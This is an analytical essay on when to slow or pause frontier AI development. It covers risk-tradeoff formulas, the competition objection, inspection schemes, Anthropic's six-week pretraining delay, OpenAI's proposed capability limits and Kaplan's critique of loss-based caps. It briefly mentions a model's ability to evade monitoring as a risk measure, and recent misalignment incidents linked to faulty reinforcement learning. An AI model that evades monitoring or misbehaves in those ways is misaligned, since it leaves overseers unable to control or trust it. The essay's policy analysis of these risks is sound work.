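A hospital or a small country can only predict when advanced AI will arrive. A company can decide when to train and release its own models, but when advanced AI arrives also depends on how closely the company's rivals follow. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

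If those gaps are right, a leading company that stopped altogether would postpone a given capability by a few months, until the next company reached it. The American government could stop all its companies and gain perhaps 6 to 12 months. The United States and China together could choose a much later date, for as long as both kept to the agreement and nobody else could afford to build the system. (These are rough figures, since followers also learn from the leader and might slow down without one.)

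When an American president asks when superintelligence will arrive, the answer depends partly on American policy. Forecasts that leave out a deliberate slowdown can't show that one is impossible.

### When waiting lowers the total risk

Someone who can choose the deployment date still has to decide how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but it also prolongs other dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove. A simple model of this tradeoff assumes that deployment happens once and either causes a catastrophe or ends all the other dangers.

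Let x be the chance that deploying the system now causes a catastrophe, and s the share of that risk that another year of safety work would remove. Let b be the yearly chance of a catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war. A year's wait then removes s × x of risk. It adds b × (1 − x), because a catastrophe during the wait changes the outcome only if the deployment would have gone well. Waiting lowers the total risk as long as

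s × x > b × (1 − x), or x > b / (b + s)

Bostrom's rule for when to launch has almost the same form, but he also counts deaths from ordinary causes during the wait, so he recommends much shorter delays.

Suppose the system currently has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year. In the first year, safety work removes about two percentage points while other dangers add less than a tenth of a point. The formula puts the stopping point at a risk of about 1%.

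| Wait before deployment | Risk from deployment | Risk during the wait | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 10 years | 7.4% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 30 years | 1.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 60 years | 0.05% | 5.8% | 5.9% |

The best wait is about 30 years, though most of the benefit comes in the first ten. No delay, however long, brings the total risk below 3.9%. A society that tolerated only 2.1% from all these dangers together would have to speed up safety work or reduce the other dangers too.

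The answer depends on who is choosing. A government that put its own yearly chance of destruction in a war at 1%, and cared mainly about its own survival, would stop waiting after about eight years, at a risk of 9%. That would be far too early for humanity as a whole. The answer also depends on how people use the time. If a pause stopped safety research along with everything else, s would be zero and waiting would only add risk.

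### The 2022 estimate

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives figures for both sides of this comparison. It distinguishes *state risks*, such as an asteroid strike, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from *step risks*, which come with a single event such as the creation of superintelligence. Delay increases state risk, but it can reduce step risk if people use the time to prepare.

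The paper guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. For the state risks, it uses estimates from Ord's *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe in a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 for all natural dangers together. With other environmental damage and natural pandemics, the total comes to about 0.003% a year.

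A year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. Even the fifty-year delay needed to bring the AI risk down to nearly zero would add only about 0.15 percentage points of risk.

Dangers from other new technologies complicate the comparison. Ord's estimates for these, including engineered pandemics, add up to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first and went well, it might protect people from all of them, whereas if it came last, people would have to survive each of them and then AI as well. The paper concludes that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if these other dangers are growing or are larger than the danger from AI.

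But how fast the danger builds up matters more than its total size. If the 8% were spread evenly over a century, it would be 0.08 points a year, and a year's delay would still remove about twelve times as much risk as it added. The two would be close only if most of the danger fell within a decade or so. The paper's case for delay is stronger than its conclusion suggests, provided that each year of delay removes roughly one point of risk, as the paper assumes. That figure is the weakest in the calculation, because nobody has measured it and it comes from a guess that alignment would take about fifty years to solve.

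The paper also warns of a *hardware overhang*, a stock of cheap, powerful chips that builds up while nobody uses them to create superintelligence. If chips keep improving during a delay, small groups with no safety staff may eventually afford what only large companies can afford now. A delay that also slows chip production avoids some of this, but chipmakers have strong reasons to resist it.

### The competition objection

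These calculations assume that one decision-maker controls deployment, but a developer that waits may be overtaken by a less careful one. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

Suppose a careful developer could deploy today with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or in a year with a 5% risk. A careless rival's system would carry a 20% risk. If the rival has a probability p of deploying first during that year, the total risk from waiting is

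p × 20% + (1 − p) × 5%

This is below 10% only if p, the chance that the rival gets there first, is less than one third. A six-week wait lowers the careful developer's own risk only to about 9.2%, so it is worthwhile only if the rival's chance of getting there first is below 7%. If the companies are a few months apart, that chance might well be below 7% for the six-week wait but one third or more for the longer wait.

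The objection depends on two assumptions that a company has a strong incentive to make. The first is that the rival is more dangerous. If the rival's system would also carry a 10% risk, waiting a year can't make matters worse, whatever p is. But if five companies each believe they are the most careful, all five will hurry, and at least four of them will be wrong. The second assumption is that deploying first stops the rival from deploying at all. If it doesn't, the world faces both companies' risks.

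### Agreements, inspectors and laws

An agreement between developers would bring p close to zero and remove the argument for hurrying. The dispute is over who has to agree. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In September he proposed that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, while the United States sought safety agreements with China and kept its export controls.

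Lifland thinks this relies too much on slowing down at home, since the American lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks safety work needs. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. His plan takes the competition objection seriously but requires a government to test whether an agreement is possible rather than assume the answer. However, a pause that failed to bring China into negotiations would use up part of the lead.

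An agreement also needs a way to detect violations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI does, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee the AI agents. Outside evaluators from several organisations would work inside Anthropic and check the figures. American companies could use such a scheme fairly soon to reassure one another. It would do little to reassure the US government about a laboratory in China that admitted no evaluators, so an international agreement would still need something like the chip-based checks described earlier.

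A law can bind competitors who would never sign an agreement. Amodei's November essay outlines such a law, with five parts: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI development. Under it, the government could block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

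That last power would put the fixed-threshold approach into law, and it has the same main difficulty. Lifland supports it but expects disputed judgement calls, given the state of risk-assessment science. He sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can measure computing power much more easily than risk, but a cap would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research.

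Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own, because a company that expects a large disaster to ruin it has nothing more to lose from a larger one, and no court would be left to hold it liable after human extinction.

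Until such laws exist, a developer has to decide for itself when competition justifies proceeding. It could commit in advance to proceeding only if it has found out how far ahead its rivals are, seriously tried to reach an agreement with them, and said what would make it stop. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German atomic bomb, and left in 1944 when it became clear that Germany wouldn't build one. Most of his colleagues stayed, even though the original reason for the race was gone.

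The hardest condition to set is how much evidence of benefit a developer needs. Requiring expected benefits to be ten times the expected harm would protect the public from developers who skew estimates in their own favor, but it might also stop honest developers from ever taking a serious risk while dishonest ones carried on. A developer could instead require 95% confidence that going ahead does more good than harm, and ask people with no stake in the company to judge whether it has reached that level. This is more workable, though the outsiders would still depend on what the company shows them.

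### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

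The delay is therefore tied to a level of safety, with a provisional date. It is a real case of the fixed-threshold approach, in which a company lets the schedule slip because its safeguards aren't good enough. But Amodei didn't express the standard as a probability of harm in his announcement, and the company that wants to start training also decides when it has met the standard. The clearest test of how firm the standard is will come in January, if the work is unfinished and a rival is about to overtake the company.

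The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, including most of the work that leads to dangerous capabilities. The estimate does not address how much risk is acceptable.

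Two or three days would give the world little extra time to prepare. In the earlier example, where a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, it would lower the risk by about 0.014 percentage points. But Amodei gave a narrower purpose, mainly to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The staff get six weeks for that work, so six weeks is the right figure to judge by. It is still short compared with the three years that the security task force allowed for protection against the most capable state hackers.

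Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. For a law, Amodei suggests starting at 60 to 90 days. A new capability triggers the wait, but its length is fixed, so Anthropic could use the model for this research on the fifteenth day even if nobody had learned anything about its safety.

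| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and they assume that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement adds little evidence.

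Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that his present proposals would not gain that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he ought to stop the car. The comparison fairly reflects how little the 14-day rule would slow development, but it is less fair to the rule as a first experiment, since Lifland sees some value in practising a technique that governments could later make stricter.

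### OpenAI's limit and Kaplan's criticism

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

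This proposal ties its limits to capability. It resembles the if-then commitments of 2023, except that all the leading companies would share the same limits, which would address the competition objection if they all complied. It sets no date, and on its face it would let development wait indefinitely.

A shared limit needs a common measure, and eight days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so better models have lower perplexity. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight on average has a perplexity of 8. (Researchers often use its logarithm, called *loss*, which ranks models in the same order.) Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so perplexity tracks the underlying progress.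 Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for solving problems. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the figures he used, which compare four OpenAI models on a combined score for general ability.

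| Model | Ability score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Almost the same as o1 |
| o1 | 142.5 | Almost the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower than o3 |
| o3 | 149 | Higher than GPT-4.5 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also objects that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

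These are strong objections to using loss alone, but they don't show that a cap would achieve nothing. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied models whose weights anyone can download. He estimated that at a fixed perplexity their abilities rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly, because companies under a cap would put all their effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

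Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These also measure capabilities, though the ability to evade monitoring is closer to risk than perplexity is. None of them determines where the limit should be, so someone would still have to decide, for example, how well a model may evade monitoring before the danger is too great. That decision depends on how much risk people will accept.

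Even a leaky cap could add much more than two or three days. At half speed, the 18 dangerous months in Gan's model would become 36, just long enough for safety research to finish even if it is half as productive as expected. But a company would have that extra time only if its rivals accepted the cap too.
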